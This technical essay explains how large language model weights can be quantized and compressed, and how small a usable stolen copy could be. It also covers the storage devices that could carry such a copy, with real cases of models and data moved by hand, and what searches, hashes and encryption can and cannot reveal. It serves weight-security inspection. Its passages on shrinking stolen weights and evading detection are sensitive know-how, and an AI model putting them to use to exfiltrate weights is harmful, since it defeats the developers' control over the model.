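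Another family of methods removes outliers by rotating the numbers before rounding. A pair such as 0.6 and 0 can become 0.42 and 0.42, and rotating the inputs to match keeps the output the same. Shang and colleagues had a language model write, test and revise quantization programs that combined such steps. Across seven models, the resulting method, HiRes, had the lowest score on a measure that balances average damage with damage to the worst-affected model. Post-training quantization is therefore still improving, and someone who holds a 16-bit copy can apply each improvement as it appears.

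Mixture-of-experts models are harder to calibrate. In the 375B model, each token goes to only eight of the 192 experts in a layer, so a rarely chosen expert may receive very few calibration tokens, and its largest inputs may not be among them. The scale for its inputs would then be too small, and the model would clip large values later. The developers avoided this by sending every calibration token through every expert. They accepted that some scales would be larger than necessary because they considered clipping large values worse than rounding small ones more coarsely.

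### Training a model to tolerate the rounding

Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training. The program keeps a full-precision copy of every weight, rounds it at each step, computes the model's error with the rounded version and then adjusts the full-precision copy. For example, at a scale of 2⁻⁶, a weight of 0.021 rounds to 0.0234. The next value down is 0.0156, and the boundary between the two is 0.0195. If training lowers the weight by 0.0006 per step, the rounded value stays at 0.0234 for two steps and drops to 0.0156 on the third. The full-precision copy lets small changes add up, as the 32-bit copy does in ordinary training.

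Rounding also interferes with calculating how much to change each weight during training. The rounded value stays constant between jumps, so the slope of the error with respect to the full-precision weight is zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy, called the straight-through estimator, is an approximation that computes the slope at the rounded weight and applies it to the full-precision one. Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026) argue in *QUASAR* that this mismatch is why quantization-aware training tends to level off at a slightly higher error. Their method chooses the rounding in each block to protect the weights that affect the error most, which it identifies from the running average of squared slopes that Adam already stores.

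They tested it on Google's small Gemma-4 E4B model, which Google had also released in a quantization-aware version. After about 600 million tokens of training, their version scored 1.8 points higher on average than Google's. That is very little training compared with the 15.1 trillion tokens used to train the 375B K2-Horizon model before its later stages.

This kind of training also doesn't require the developer's data. Xu and colleagues had the original model answer a set of prompts, then trained the quantized copy to match the original's probabilities for each next token. Most of their runs used one machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, and the largest, for a model with 230 billion parameters, used 32 chips. Someone who had stolen 16-bit weights could do the same. For a model with trillions of parameters, though, the training would take far more equipment than simple rounding, and so would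 be harder to conceal.

A developer can also use 4-bit numbers from the beginning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, trained OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss design from scratch, rounding weights, layer inputs and slopes to MXFP4 in nearly all of the large multiplications. Two of their measures show what makes this difficult:

- Ordinary rounding turns many small slopes into zero, so the program rounded slopes at random, with odds that make the average correct. A scaled value of 0.384, for example, lies between 0 and 0.5 and would round up about 77% of the time.
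- Some weights sat near a boundary and kept jumping between two values while the full-precision weight barely moved. Every 200 steps the program found weights whose rounded version had travelled more than four times as far as the full-precision one, and set them to their rounded value.

The 4-bit model's final error on unseen text was 3.3350, against 3.3283 for the same model in BF16. The difference of 0.007 means that it gave the correct next token about 0.7% less probability on average. It needed 5% more training steps to reach a target score, or 20% more without the second measure. The researchers simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on chips that compute at higher precision, so the result covers accuracy but not speed. The program kept a full-precision copy of the weights throughout training, so the training state is still large even though the finished model is small.

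### Which flagship models come in about 4 bits

The developers of two of the largest open model families of 2026 release them in roughly 4-bit form. Moonshot AI applied quantization-aware training to Kimi K3 from supervised fine-tuning onward, the stage where a model that can already predict text learns from example answers how to respond to requests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes similar training for that model's experts, also after the main training run. DeepSeek has kept this approach in a later version, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for which *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) lists MXFP4 experts.

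None of these developers quantizes everything to 4 bits. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) compares what several of them excluded. In gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI stored the expert weights in MXFP4 but excluded the attention layers, the router, and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. Moonshot AI made the same exceptions in Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model with experts in a 4-bit integer format, and also excluded the components that every token uses. DeepSeek stores most of the parameters outside the experts in 8 bits. According to the survey, experts take up most of the memory and contain few outliers, so quantizing them saves the most memory and does the least damage.

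The K2-Horizon developers found the same with 8-bit weights. Quantizing only the experts left the average on three tests unchanged. Quantizing attention and the ordinary layers as well saved just 6 GB more, out of about 390 GB, and lowered the average by almost a point.

The format of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights is less certain. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face has the label "8-bit precision", but software can pack two 4-bit codes into one 8-bit number, so the weights could be in either 8-bit or 4-bit format. Other developers offer a choice of formats. The largest K2-Horizon model is available in BF16, 8-bit and NVFP4 versions, and Mistral AI has released Mistral Large 3 in 8-bit and NVFP4 versions.

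### What the rounding costs in accuracy

Tests of 4-bit models often involve rounding both the weights and the activations, which are the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model runs. Activations are not in the weight files, so rounding them saves no storage. Developers do it for speed, because NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply in 4 bits only when both the weight and the activation are in 4-bit form. Someone who only wants smaller files can leave the activations at 16 bits and accept slower answers.

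*K2-Horizon* separates the effect of quantizing the weights from that of quantizing the activations. It compares three versions of the 375B model that have the same 4-bit expert weights but different activation precision. The versions were tested on IFEval (following explicit instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks). Compared with the BF16 model, the average score rose by 0.75 points with 16-bit activations, and fell by 0.07 points with 8-bit activations and 0.74 points with 4-bit activations.

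The developers attribute the loss to rounding the activations, and the order of the results fits that explanation. But each result comes from a single run. Coarser weights are unlikely to have improved the model, so the gain of 0.75 is probably due to chance, which could also produce a loss of 0.74. There is stronger evidence that rounding the weights alone did no measurable harm. The version with 16-bit activations also scored slightly above BF16 on two harder tests, one of broad knowledge and one of graduate-level science, and 0.2 points below it on a mathematics contest.

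Smaller models in the same family lost more. The next table gives averages over seven tests for the versions made for personal machines. The 4-bit files use Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp recipe that stores most weights in Q4_K and some at higher precision.

| K2-Horizon model | BF16 average | 4-bit average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36B (mixture of experts) | 85.3 | 85.6 | +0.3 |
| 32B | 84.7 | 85.4 | +0.7 |
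| 7B | 79.4 | 77.3 | −2.1 |
| 3.7B | 73.2 | 66.3 | −6.9 |
| 0.9B | 58.8 | 53.5 | −5.3 |

Xu and colleagues found a much larger loss in a model only slightly bigger than the 7B one. They quantized Qwen3.5-9B to Q4_K, again leaving the activations unquantized, and tested it on difficult science questions and a mathematics contest. Its science score fell from 85.9 to 77.3 and its contest score from 54 to 38. The K2-Horizon average includes both kinds of test but also easier ones, which could dilute a loss, though not enough to explain the whole difference. An average drop of 2.1 points over seven tests is about 15 points in total, while the Qwen model lost almost 25 points on two. Some models evidently tolerate rounding better than others of similar size, so anyone planning to rely on a 4-bit copy of a model would have to test that model.

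When the researchers also rounded the activations of the same Qwen model, how far its scores fell depended heavily on the format. In MXFP4, simple rounding cut its average on eight tests from 71.7 to 44.3, and its score on the mathematics contest from 50.7 to 1.3. The average was 56.4 with GPTQ and 66.0 with quantization-aware training. In NVFP4, the average was 65.4 with simple rounding, 63.3 with GPTQ and 68.9 with quantization-aware training. GPTQ's lower score than simple rounding shows that preserving each layer's outputs on the calibration data does not guarantee a better model.

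Larger models' scores again fell less. On four science, mathematics and programming tests, MiniMax M2.7, the 230-billion-parameter model, scored 66.9 in its original 8-bit form and 66.6 after simple rounding to NVFP4 with 4-bit activations. After quantization-aware training it scored 69.1, higher than the original, which suggests that differences of a point or two on these tests are weak evidence of quantization's effect. Together with the 375B result, this makes it likely that 4-bit weights would barely lower the scores of a frontier model with trillions of parameters on tests of this kind. However, no published comparison covers the closed models, and the Qwen result is a reason not to assume that every model behaves alike.

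### What short tests can miss

Most of these tests ask for one answer to one short question. A model working as an agent may take hundreds of steps, each depending on the ones before. If rounding added a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake to each step, a test of single answers would hardly detect it, but over 1,000 steps the chance of at least one mistake would be 63%. The 0.1% figure is illustrative, and a good agent can notice and correct some of its errors. Counathe and colleagues cite research that found that quantization errors can build up over long texts and that quantized models can develop biases the originals lack.

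Mistral AI has encountered the problem with long texts. Its *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* model card reported performance similar to the 8-bit version's but a drop on inputs above 64,000 tokens, for which it recommended the 8-bit version. It also reported slightly worse results on images, probably because the calibration data were mainly text. A later notice announced recalibrated weights that should bring long-text performance close to the original's. At least part of the loss therefore came from the calibration and could be avoided at 4 bits. On its page for *Mistral Small 4*, a smaller model, the company still warned users to expect weaker performance on long texts from the NVFP4 version.

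The K2-Horizon results leave the same question open. The 375B model accepts up to 512,000 tokens, but its quantization tests were short, and the developers caution that these tests do not establish accuracy at that length. They also published no agent scores for the 4-bit version. The abilities that make a frontier model most worth stealing, such as carrying out long software projects or cyberattacks, are therefore among those where the harm from rounding is least well known.

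### Why the saving comes only once

Converting weights from BF16 to MXFP4 cuts them from 16 bits each to 4.25, which shrinks them by a factor of about 3.8. Kimi K3's experts are already in MXFP4, so its 1.56 TB download includes that saving. A second fourfold reduction would leave about 1.1 bits per weight, barely more than the one bit needed to store a plus or minus sign. Converting the experts to NVFP4 or Q4_K would enlarge them from 1.45 TB to 1.53 TB.

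Expanding the files to BF16 first would not help. Every expanded weight already equals a listed value times a power of two, so rounding it to MXFP4 again in the same blocks gives back the same weight. Storing the roughly 57 billion parameters outside the experts at 4.5 bits instead of 16 would save 0.08 TB, about 5% of the download, but developers usually keep these parameters at higher precision because rounding them does the most harm.

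Formats below 4 bits can shrink the files further, but by much less than the first step did. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, an unofficial version of Kimi K3, stores the experts at 2.5 bits. If that figure includes the scales and the other parameters are unchanged, the files would take up about 0.96 TB, a reduction by a factor of 1.6.

An inspector therefore needs to know the format of the original weights as well as their size. If a developer declares 10 TB of weights in BF16, a usable 4-bit copy might take about 3 TB. If the declared weights are already in MXFP4, converting them to another 4-bit format would not make the copy smaller.

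## How far compression can go

A program can shrink a 4-bit file further by re-encoding the same numbers more efficiently or by discarding more of the information in them. Re-encoding shrinks BF16 weights by about 30%, but files like Kimi K3's by only about 5%. Discarding information has reduced Kimi K3 from 1.56 TB to under 0.6 TB in public releases, with a loss of quality that the people who made those files have only partly measured.

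### Re-encoding without loss

Lossless compression gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. Suppose half the entries in a file are A, a quarter are B, an eighth are C and an eighth are D. Codes of equal length would take 2 bits per entry. With the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, the average falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits, and a program can still restore the file exactly. The lowest average that any such code can reach is the entropy,

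H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the share of entries with the value x. In the example H is also 1.75 bits, so no code for single entries can do better. If all four values were equally common, H would be 2 bits and there would be nothing to save.

Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured the entropy of each part of a BF16 weight in several language models. The sign bit and the seven mantissa bits, which give the number's digits, carry almost as much information as they can hold. The eight exponent bits, which give the number's scale as a power of two, carry only about 2.6 bits of information. The models use around 40 of the 256 possible exponents.

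Exponents are predictable because most weights in a layer have similar sizes. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 30% lie between half a standard deviation and one standard deviation from zero, 27% between one and two, and 19% between a quarter and a half. Each range spans a doubling, which takes roughly one exponent, so three exponents cover about three-quarters of the weights. The entropy of the full exponent distribution is about 2.5 bits, close to the measured value and within the range of 1.6 to 2.67 bits that *To Compress or Not* (2025) derives for this case. The other bits have no such pattern, because positive and negative weights are about equally common and the digits within one doubling are spread almost evenly.

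The theoretical minimum for a typical BF16 weight is therefore about 1 + 2.6 + 7 = 10.6 bits, or 34% less than 16. DFloat11, the format Zhang and colleagues designed, uses about 11 bits. It reduced the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from 812 GB to 551 GB, which let the model run on one machine with eight 80 GB chips. The compressed model's answers were bit-for-bit identical to the original's.

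Since the first methods already came close to the limit, later work has mostly made decompression faster. *ZipServ* (2026) examined 3,875 grids of weights and found that a short run of consecutive exponents covers 97% of the weights on average, so fixed-length codes, which chips can decode more easily, lose little compression. Cloudflare's *Unweight* makes a model 22% smaller. It saves less than DFloat11 partly because it compresses only one type of layer, as the title of Nikulin's technical report (2026) indicates. Tan, Chen and colleagues achieved the largest savings in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026), cutting the size of one 14-billion-parameter model by 34% and a larger mixture-of-experts model by 37%.

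Eight-bit weights have fewer exponent bits to compress. In *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, Heilper and Singer (2025) reduced the size of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B by 17%. Yang and colleagues (2026) saved up to 26.9% on models of up to 671 billion parameters in the published version of *To Compress or Not*.

Compression saves even less on 4-bit files. Each block's scale already records the predictable part of its weights, and dividing the weights by the scale spreads them fairly evenly over the available values. If the weights follow a bell curve, a 4-bit MXFP4 code carries roughly 3.8 bits of information. Heilper and Singer found that 4-bit codes looked almost random and that compressing them saved nothing. The scales shrank to 55% of their original size, but they took up only 39 GB of a 395 GB version of DeepSeek-R1 in NVFP4, so the total saving was about 5%.

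The same rates give a similar result for Kimi K3. Its scales occupy about 85 GB and its 16-bit parameters about 114 GB. Saving 45% on the scales and 30% on the 16-bit parameters would remove about 72 GB and leave 1.49 TB.

Tan and colleagues found somewhat more to save in AWQ files, which are 1.1 to 1.3 times as large as their entropy. They also mention possible reductions of up to tenfold, but these apply to plain 4-bit formats without a scale for each small block. Such formats round most weights to the same few values, which destroys most of the information. The file therefore compresses very well, but the model would probably work badly.

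### Rounding to two bits and below

A ternary weight has three possible values (−1, 0 and +1, multiplied by a scale), so it carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, which is why people call such models "1.58-bit". Storage can come close to this limit, because five ternary weights have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations and so fit into one byte, at 1.6 bits each.

*Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) shows how the quality of Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, declines as its weights are stored in fewer bits. The table includes two of the paper's eight tests, MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%) and MathQA (a set of mathematics word problems).

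| Average bits per expert weight | Memory | MMLU | MathQA | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 96.8 GB | 67.9 | 41.6 | 72.7 |
| 3 | 19.3 GB | 64.8 | 39.4 | 70.9 |
| 2.5 | 16.1 GB | 58.2 | 36.3 | 68.4 |
| 2 | 13.1 GB | 50.3 | 30.2 | 62.6 |
| 1.75 | 11.7 GB | 44.8 | 27.0 | 59.0 |

Going from 16 bits to 3 made the model five times smaller and lowered the average score by about 2 points. Going from 3 bits to 2 made the model only another third smaller and lowered the score by 8 more points. The results below 3 bits depend on giving some experts more bits than others. When every expert had exactly 2 bits, the average score was 58.7.

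A smaller model fared worse. In *GEMQ* (2026), the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2-Lite averaged 64.2 at 16 bits, 60.7 at 2.5 bits and 53.8 at 2 bits. Its MMLU score at 2 bits was 28.6, down from 54.9 and barely better than guessing.

### How 1.64 bits per weight became a 3.96 GiB file

Labels such as "2-bit" and "1.58-bit" usually describe only the converted weights. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B* (Malik, Devan and Mehra, 2026) gives enough detail to compare the label with the actual file size. It describes converting most of a small open model to ternary weights without retraining. Each group of weights has an offset μ and a scale α, so each weight in it can be μ − α, μ or μ + α. The roughly 3.6% of weights that matter most get a second ternary number to correct the error left by the first. At 1.585 bits per ternary number, the average is 1.036 × 1.585 ≈ 1.64 bits per converted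 weight.

At that rate, a model with 4.45 billion parameters would take up about 0.85 GiB. (A GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a GB.) The packed file is 3.96 GiB, down from 8.29 GiB.

| Part of the file | Size |
|---|---|
| 3.63 billion ternary weights at 1.64 bits | 0.69 GiB |
| Tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, in BF16 | 1.45 GiB |
| Extra grids that rotate the numbers before rounding | 0.08 GiB |
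| Remainder | 1.74 GiB |

The BF16 tables explain less than half of the excess. The rest must be mainly scales, offsets and inefficient packing. The "1.58-bit" model averages 7.6 bits per parameter. Storing the same 3.63 billion weights in Q4_K, an ordinary 4-bit format, and leaving the tables in BF16 would take about 3.35 GiB, which is less than the ternary file takes.

The compressed model is also considerably less accurate than the original. Its average score over ten comparisons fell from 64.5% to 54.7%. On BoolQ, where the model answers yes-or-no questions about a given passage, the score fell only from 84.7% to 81.4%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions it must answer from memory, the score fell from 54.0% to 38.6%, and on MMLU it fell from 68.5% to 51.0%.

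The gap between the labelled and actual bits per parameter should be much smaller for a frontier model, because its tables make up a tiny share of the total. If Kimi K3's experts were compressed to 1.64 bits per parameter, including overheads, and everything else were left at 16 bits, the files would take up 0.67 TB, an average of 1.9 bits per parameter.

### Low-bit versions of Kimi K3

People have published files of about that size. Unsloth, a company that makes software for training and quantizing models, offers "1-bit" and "2-bit" versions on its *Kimi K3* page. It measures their quality by how often the compressed model's most likely next token matches the original's. In the table, the bits per parameter are the file size divided by Kimi K3's original 2.78 trillion parameters.

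| Version of Kimi K3 | Size | Bits per parameter | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's release | 1.56 TB | 4.5 | Reference |
| Unsloth "2-bit" | 0.86 TB | 2.5 | Same next token about 90% of the time |
| Unsloth "1-bit" | 0.59 TB | 1.7 | Same next token about 79% of the time |
| "1-bit" with 7% of experts removed | under 0.55 TB | under 1.6 | Close to a similar file with all experts |
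| Smallest version | 0.33 TB | 0.95 | MMLU 79.5, against 85 for the original |

A different token is not always a mistake, since many sentences can continue in several good ways. Still, a model that departs from the original at one token in five will soon write a different text. Larger models also seem to stay closer to their originals when compressed. Unsloth's *Dynamic 3.0 GGUFs* lists a 6.2 GB version of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, or about 1.8 bits per parameter, that matches its original only about 72% of the time.

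The smallest version comes from a Hugging Face user. The user's page, *Kimi K3 GGUF*, reports that the file scores 94.5% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, which matches the original model. It reports 92.5% on the AIME mathematics contest, compared with 96% for the original. The user has not disclosed the method, and the page's description does not seem to match the file's size. It lists every expert as present and the format as IQ1_S, which takes about 1.56 bits per weight. At that rate the experts alone would need about 530 GB, but the whole file is 330 GB, so some of the parameters must be missing, shared or in a smaller format. Until someone else tests the file on harder and longer tasks, it is weak evidence that a trillion-parameter model works well at less than one bit per parameter.

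### Removing experts and layers

Pruning means deleting parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, the natural choice is to delete the experts that contribute least, and the router then chooses among the rest. Another Hugging Face user's page, also called *Kimi K3 GGUF*, describes a version with 64 of the 896 experts removed from each layer. The user removed them to bring the file below 512 GiB, and found no statistically significant difference in text prediction between this file and a similar one that kept all the experts. Such a test could easily miss the loss of a rare skill that only a few experts support.

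NVIDIA combined pruning, rounding and retraining in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026). The original model has 120 billion parameters (240 GB in BF16) and 512 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. NVIDIA trained a small network to choose how many experts to keep in each layer (between 240 and 496) and how wide to make them. This cut the model to 74 billion parameters. NVIDIA then trained the smaller model to imitate the original on 120 billion tokens, which took 128 chips about 64 hours. It also gave the model further training on specific skills.

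The last step was to round the experts to 2.06 bits per weight and train the model again on 26 billion tokens to recover some of the lost accuracy. This shrank the file from 148 GB to 22.1 GB. The layers outside the experts stayed at higher precision, so the file averages 2.4 bits per remaining parameter, or about 1.5 bits per parameter of the original model.

| Test | Original | Pruned | Pruned and rounded | Share of original score lost |
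|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience (recall of facts) | 26.0 | 21.8 | 16.9 | 35% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 61.9 | 53.9 | 51.0 | 18% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 47.3 | 44.5 | 41.0 | 13% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure information online) | 71.5 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.8 | 88.8 | 86.4 | 5% |

Except on recall of facts, the model lost a smaller share of its score than Mixtral, which lost about a quarter on MMLU and MathQA at 2 bits, although the tests are different. NVIDIA also reports that a large model at 2 bits performs better than a smaller one of the same file size at higher precision. But the result took a lot of computing power and suitable training data, and someone who only rounds the weights would probably lose more accuracy.

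Compression can also remove whole layers, because each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer can still use that total when one is missing. The damage can be hard to see in an average score. Unsloth cites research in which removing even seemingly unnecessary layers changed many individual answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the changes partly cancelled out in the average.

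### Is there a floor?

A file of n bits can take at most 2ⁿ different forms, so it cannot hold more than n bits of knowledge. If a model has stored 2 bits of facts for every parameter, a file with fewer than 2 bits per parameter must lose some of those facts, whatever compression method is used.

Li, who used obscure facts to estimate the sizes of closed models, cites two measurements of how much a model can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on artificial facts, whose information content is easy to calculate, and found that the models could store about 2 bits per parameter. John Morris and colleagues measured how much of its training data a model memorizes, excluding what it gets right by having learned general patterns, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. The two figures need not conflict, because a model can memorize text without being able to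 use it to answer questions.

For a model the size of Kimi K3, 2 bits per parameter come to 0.70 TB and 3.6 bits to 1.25 TB. Both measurements are upper limits on what a model can store, and nobody knows how close Kimi K3 is to them. If it were at either limit, Unsloth's "1-bit" file, which is smaller than both figures, would necessarily have lost facts. A model that has stored only half a bit of knowledge per parameter could in principle fit into a much smaller file.

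Li's results suggest that better training has not overcome the limit. Li fitted the recall scores of 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to their size and release date. At a fixed number of parameters, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the true trend may well be zero. Other research has found that the number of parameters needed for a given level of general ability halves about every 3.5 months. If recall had improved at that pace, scores would have risen by 1.29 points a month. The outside researchers who corrected the first version of Li's paper found the same flat trend in every variation they tried.

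Developers had strong reasons to improve small models during those years, and on other tests they succeeded. Using developers' published scores, Li found that results on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed model size. Results on SimpleQA, another test of facts, rose by 0.03 points a month, although only ten models had published scores on it.

This is good evidence that the number of parameters limits how many obscure facts a model can recall, but weaker evidence about how many bytes those facts need. Li counts a 4-bit parameter the same as a 16-bit one, so a model converted from BF16 to a 4-bit format without losing recall would store nearly four times as many facts per byte with no change in Li's trend. The flat trend therefore does not rule out further savings from lower precision. The case for a floor around 2 bits per parameter rests on the capacity measurements and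 on how much models degrade at about that precision.

### Skills may survive where facts do not

A lower limit on the space that facts need would matter less to an inspector if the abilities that make a model dangerous needed less space. Li argues that they might, because a method of reasoning is a general procedure that applies to many problems, and better training can fit it into fewer parameters. NVIDIA's compressed model fits this argument, since it lost 35% of its score on facts and 5% on graduate-level science. The Qwen3-4B results also fit, since the model kept most of its ability to answer questions about a passage but lost much of what it had to recall from memory.

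Other results fit this pattern less well. Mixtral's score on mathematics word problems fell from 41.6 to 30.2 at 2 bits, a loss of more than a quarter, about the same proportion as on MMLU. NVIDIA's figures may also overstate how well reasoning survives compression, because the retraining included artificial data aimed at GPQA Diamond, Terminal-Bench and SciCode. With different data, the model might have kept more factual knowledge and less reasoning skill. The evidence suggests that a developer, or anyone else with enough computing power, can choose to some extent which abilities survive compression.

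How much compression reduces a model's danger depends on the kind of harm. Finding and exploiting software flaws relies heavily on reasoning and persistence, and the compressed NVIDIA model kept 82% of its score on command-line tasks. A model that has lost a fact can also look it up if it has documents or a network connection, and the same model kept 93% of its score on finding obscure information online. A very small file is more likely to have lost dangerous capabilities that depend on rare technical knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

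Anyone can already download working versions of Kimi K3 that are a little over half or a third the size of the 1.56 TB version, so an inspector who assumed that every working copy takes up 1.56 TB would overlook them. A copy in storage may be even smaller. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that files meant to be restored later can be smaller than files meant for immediate use.

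## What a copy looks like on a drive or a network

Kimi K3's 1.56 TB download fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and a 1 Gbit/s internet connection can transfer it in three and a half hours. A developer can greatly slow a network transfer by limiting how much data leaves its computers, but that does not stop someone from carrying a drive out, and no one can tell what a drive holds by looking at it.

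### What fits on one device

The devices in the table below range from a camera memory card to a data-centre drive. The figures for the card come from SanDisk. Kioxia's *LC9 E3.L* specification gives the data-centre drive's dimensions and mass, and the company's product overview gives its capacity. StorageReview's *Crucial X10 Review* covers the 8 TB portable drive. ProGrade Digital lists the 16 TB one, and the retailer Adorama's page *Prograde Digital PG10 16TB USB 4.0 External SSD, Black* gives its dimensions. The tape is an LTO-10 cartridge, a format companies use for backups.

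| Device | Capacity | Dimensions | Mass | 1.56 TB copies | Does a 20 TB copy fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SanDisk Extreme microSD card | 2 TB | 15 × 11 × 1 mm | 0.26 g | 1 | No |
| Crucial X10 portable drive | 8 TB | 65 × 50 × 10 mm | 42 g | 5 | No |
| PG10 portable drive | 16 TB | 145 × 65 × 21 mm | not listed | 10 | No |
| LTO-10 tape cartridge | 30 TB | 105 × 102 × 22 mm | about 200 g | 19 | Yes |
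| Kioxia LC9 data-centre drive | 245.76 TB | 142 × 76 × 7.5 mm | at most 160 g | 157 | Yes, 12 times |

The 20 TB copy is the high estimate for GPT-5.5 in BF16. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the same model would fit on the 42 g drive. The full 20 TB would fit on eleven of the memory cards, which together weigh less than 3 g. Ten would fall slightly short because a 2 TB card has a little less than 2 TB of usable space. Portable drives that could hold the full 20 TB copy are also on sale. Mikeshouts' *Glyph Blackbox Plus U.2 Enterprise NVMe SSD* describes one with 30.72 TB in an aluminium case.

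The largest drives are made for data centres. Micron has begun shipping a 245 TB drive, the same capacity as Kioxia's, and HotHardware's *Micron Ships 245TB SSD* calls it the largest solid-state drive on sale. Memory cards have grown more slowly. SanDisk announced a 4 TB microSD card in August 2024 and planned to sell it in 2025, but according to Digital Camera World's *World's first 8TB SD and 4TB microSD cards are coming soon* (2026), even samples were only "almost ready to ship" in mid-2026. The delay makes little difference to an inspector, because the 2 TB card can already hold a whole copy of Kimi K3.

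Copying time is the total file size divided by the speed of the source, the cable or the receiving device, whichever is slowest. At 1 GB per second, 1.56 TB takes 26 minutes. ProGrade Digital lists a sustained writing speed of 2 GB per second for its 16 TB drive, which would cut this to 13 minutes. An LTO-10 tape drive writes about 0.4 GB per second and would take 65 minutes. The memory card would take 2.9 hours at its top writing speed of 150 MB per second. Its video rating guarantees a sustained speed of only 30 MB per second, at which a copy would take more than 14 hours.

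The smallest device has to stay connected for the longest time. During that time, a computer with access to the weights has to read them and write them to the device, and it can log both operations. After the copying ends, the owner of the weights has no such record of what happens to the device.

### Files that people have carried

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative and armed guards brought the weights of o3, then one of the company's leading models, to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. The weights were for a supercomputer called Venado. Keating (2026) reported in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that they travelled in locked metal briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that August that o3 was running on Venado, which had by then moved to a classified network.

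The locks and guards were there to stop anyone stealing or copying the files on the way. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but its weights were probably small enough to carry without briefcases. Even if o3 was as large as Erdil assumed GPT-4 to be, its weights would take up 3.6 TB in a 16-bit format, less than half the capacity of the 42 g drive.

A custody agreement would have to allow declared transfers of this kind. An inspector could seal the case before the trip and check the seal on arrival. An intact seal would be good evidence that nobody opened the case on the way, but it could not rule out copying before the case was sealed or after it was opened.

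The other well-documented journey involved training data. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced NVIDIA chips in a Malaysian data centre, because US rules restrict the sale of such chips to China. The engineers planned to train a model there and bring it home.

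They flew because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. That is plausible on a modest connection, since 80 TB takes 74 days at 100 Mbit/s, but it would take only about a week at 1 Gbit/s.

Accounts of this journey disagree about the amount of data. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* interpreted the figure as 80 TB on each of the 60 drives, or 4,800 TB in total. A total of 80 TB fits the Journal's wording much better. It also fits the capacity of the drives, since it works out to an ordinary 1.3 TB each, whereas the largest hard drives on sale at the time held less than 40 TB.

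The engineers returned to China with several hundred gigabytes, including the parameters of the trained model. That was about a hundredth of the data they had brought, and it could have fit on a single small drive. Customs officers might therefore have had only one drive to find on the return trip, compared with the 60 that had carried the training data. A few days after the report appeared, the Malaysian authorities were checking whether companies were using the country to evade US export controls, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Huang and Lin themselves wrote that the layers of intermediaries between chipmakers and users leave it unclear whether anyone breaks US rules.

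### What a physical search can find

X-ray scanners show the shape and density of objects, so a trained operator can recognise the circuit board, chips and metal casing of a drive inside a bag. The scanners cannot read the data, which flash memory stores as tiny electric charges in its cells. SanDisk advertises its cards as "X-ray proof", meaning that a scan does not damage the data.

Dogs can also find storage devices. Police forces in the United States train them to recognise the smell of triphenylphosphine oxide, a chemical common in the coatings of electronic components. In 2015 one of these dogs found a memory stick that investigators had missed when they searched a suspect's house in Indiana. A dog can lead a searcher to a device too small to stand out on a scan, but it reacts the same way whether the device holds model weights, other data or nothing.

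A drive that is switched off has no further signature for an inspector to detect. Kioxia's LC9 typically uses 30 watts when busy and 5 watts when idle, which it gives off as heat, but it uses no power when unplugged. Its mass is practically the same whether it is full or empty, and the files on it emit no radiation. Drives of the same model therefore leave the same physical traces whatever they store.

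To learn more, the inspector has to read the drive, which is easy if the files are unencrypted. The configuration file and the pattern of file sizes would identify an unaltered copy of Kimi K3. The inspector can also compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint of its contents, and compare it with the hash of the original. A match proves that the file is an exact copy, but this check misses altered copies, because changing a single bit changes the hash. Quantization changes almost every weight, so to recognise a quantized copy, the inspector would have to compare the weights themselves with the originals, allowing for rounding.

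Encryption prevents anyone without the key from recognizing model weights by patterns in the file's bits. Many ciphers use the key to generate a stream of random-looking bits, then flip each bit of the file where the stream has a 1. About half the bits change, in no pattern that an outsider can detect, so the encrypted file is about half ones and half zeros whether the original was a language model, a film or a blank file.

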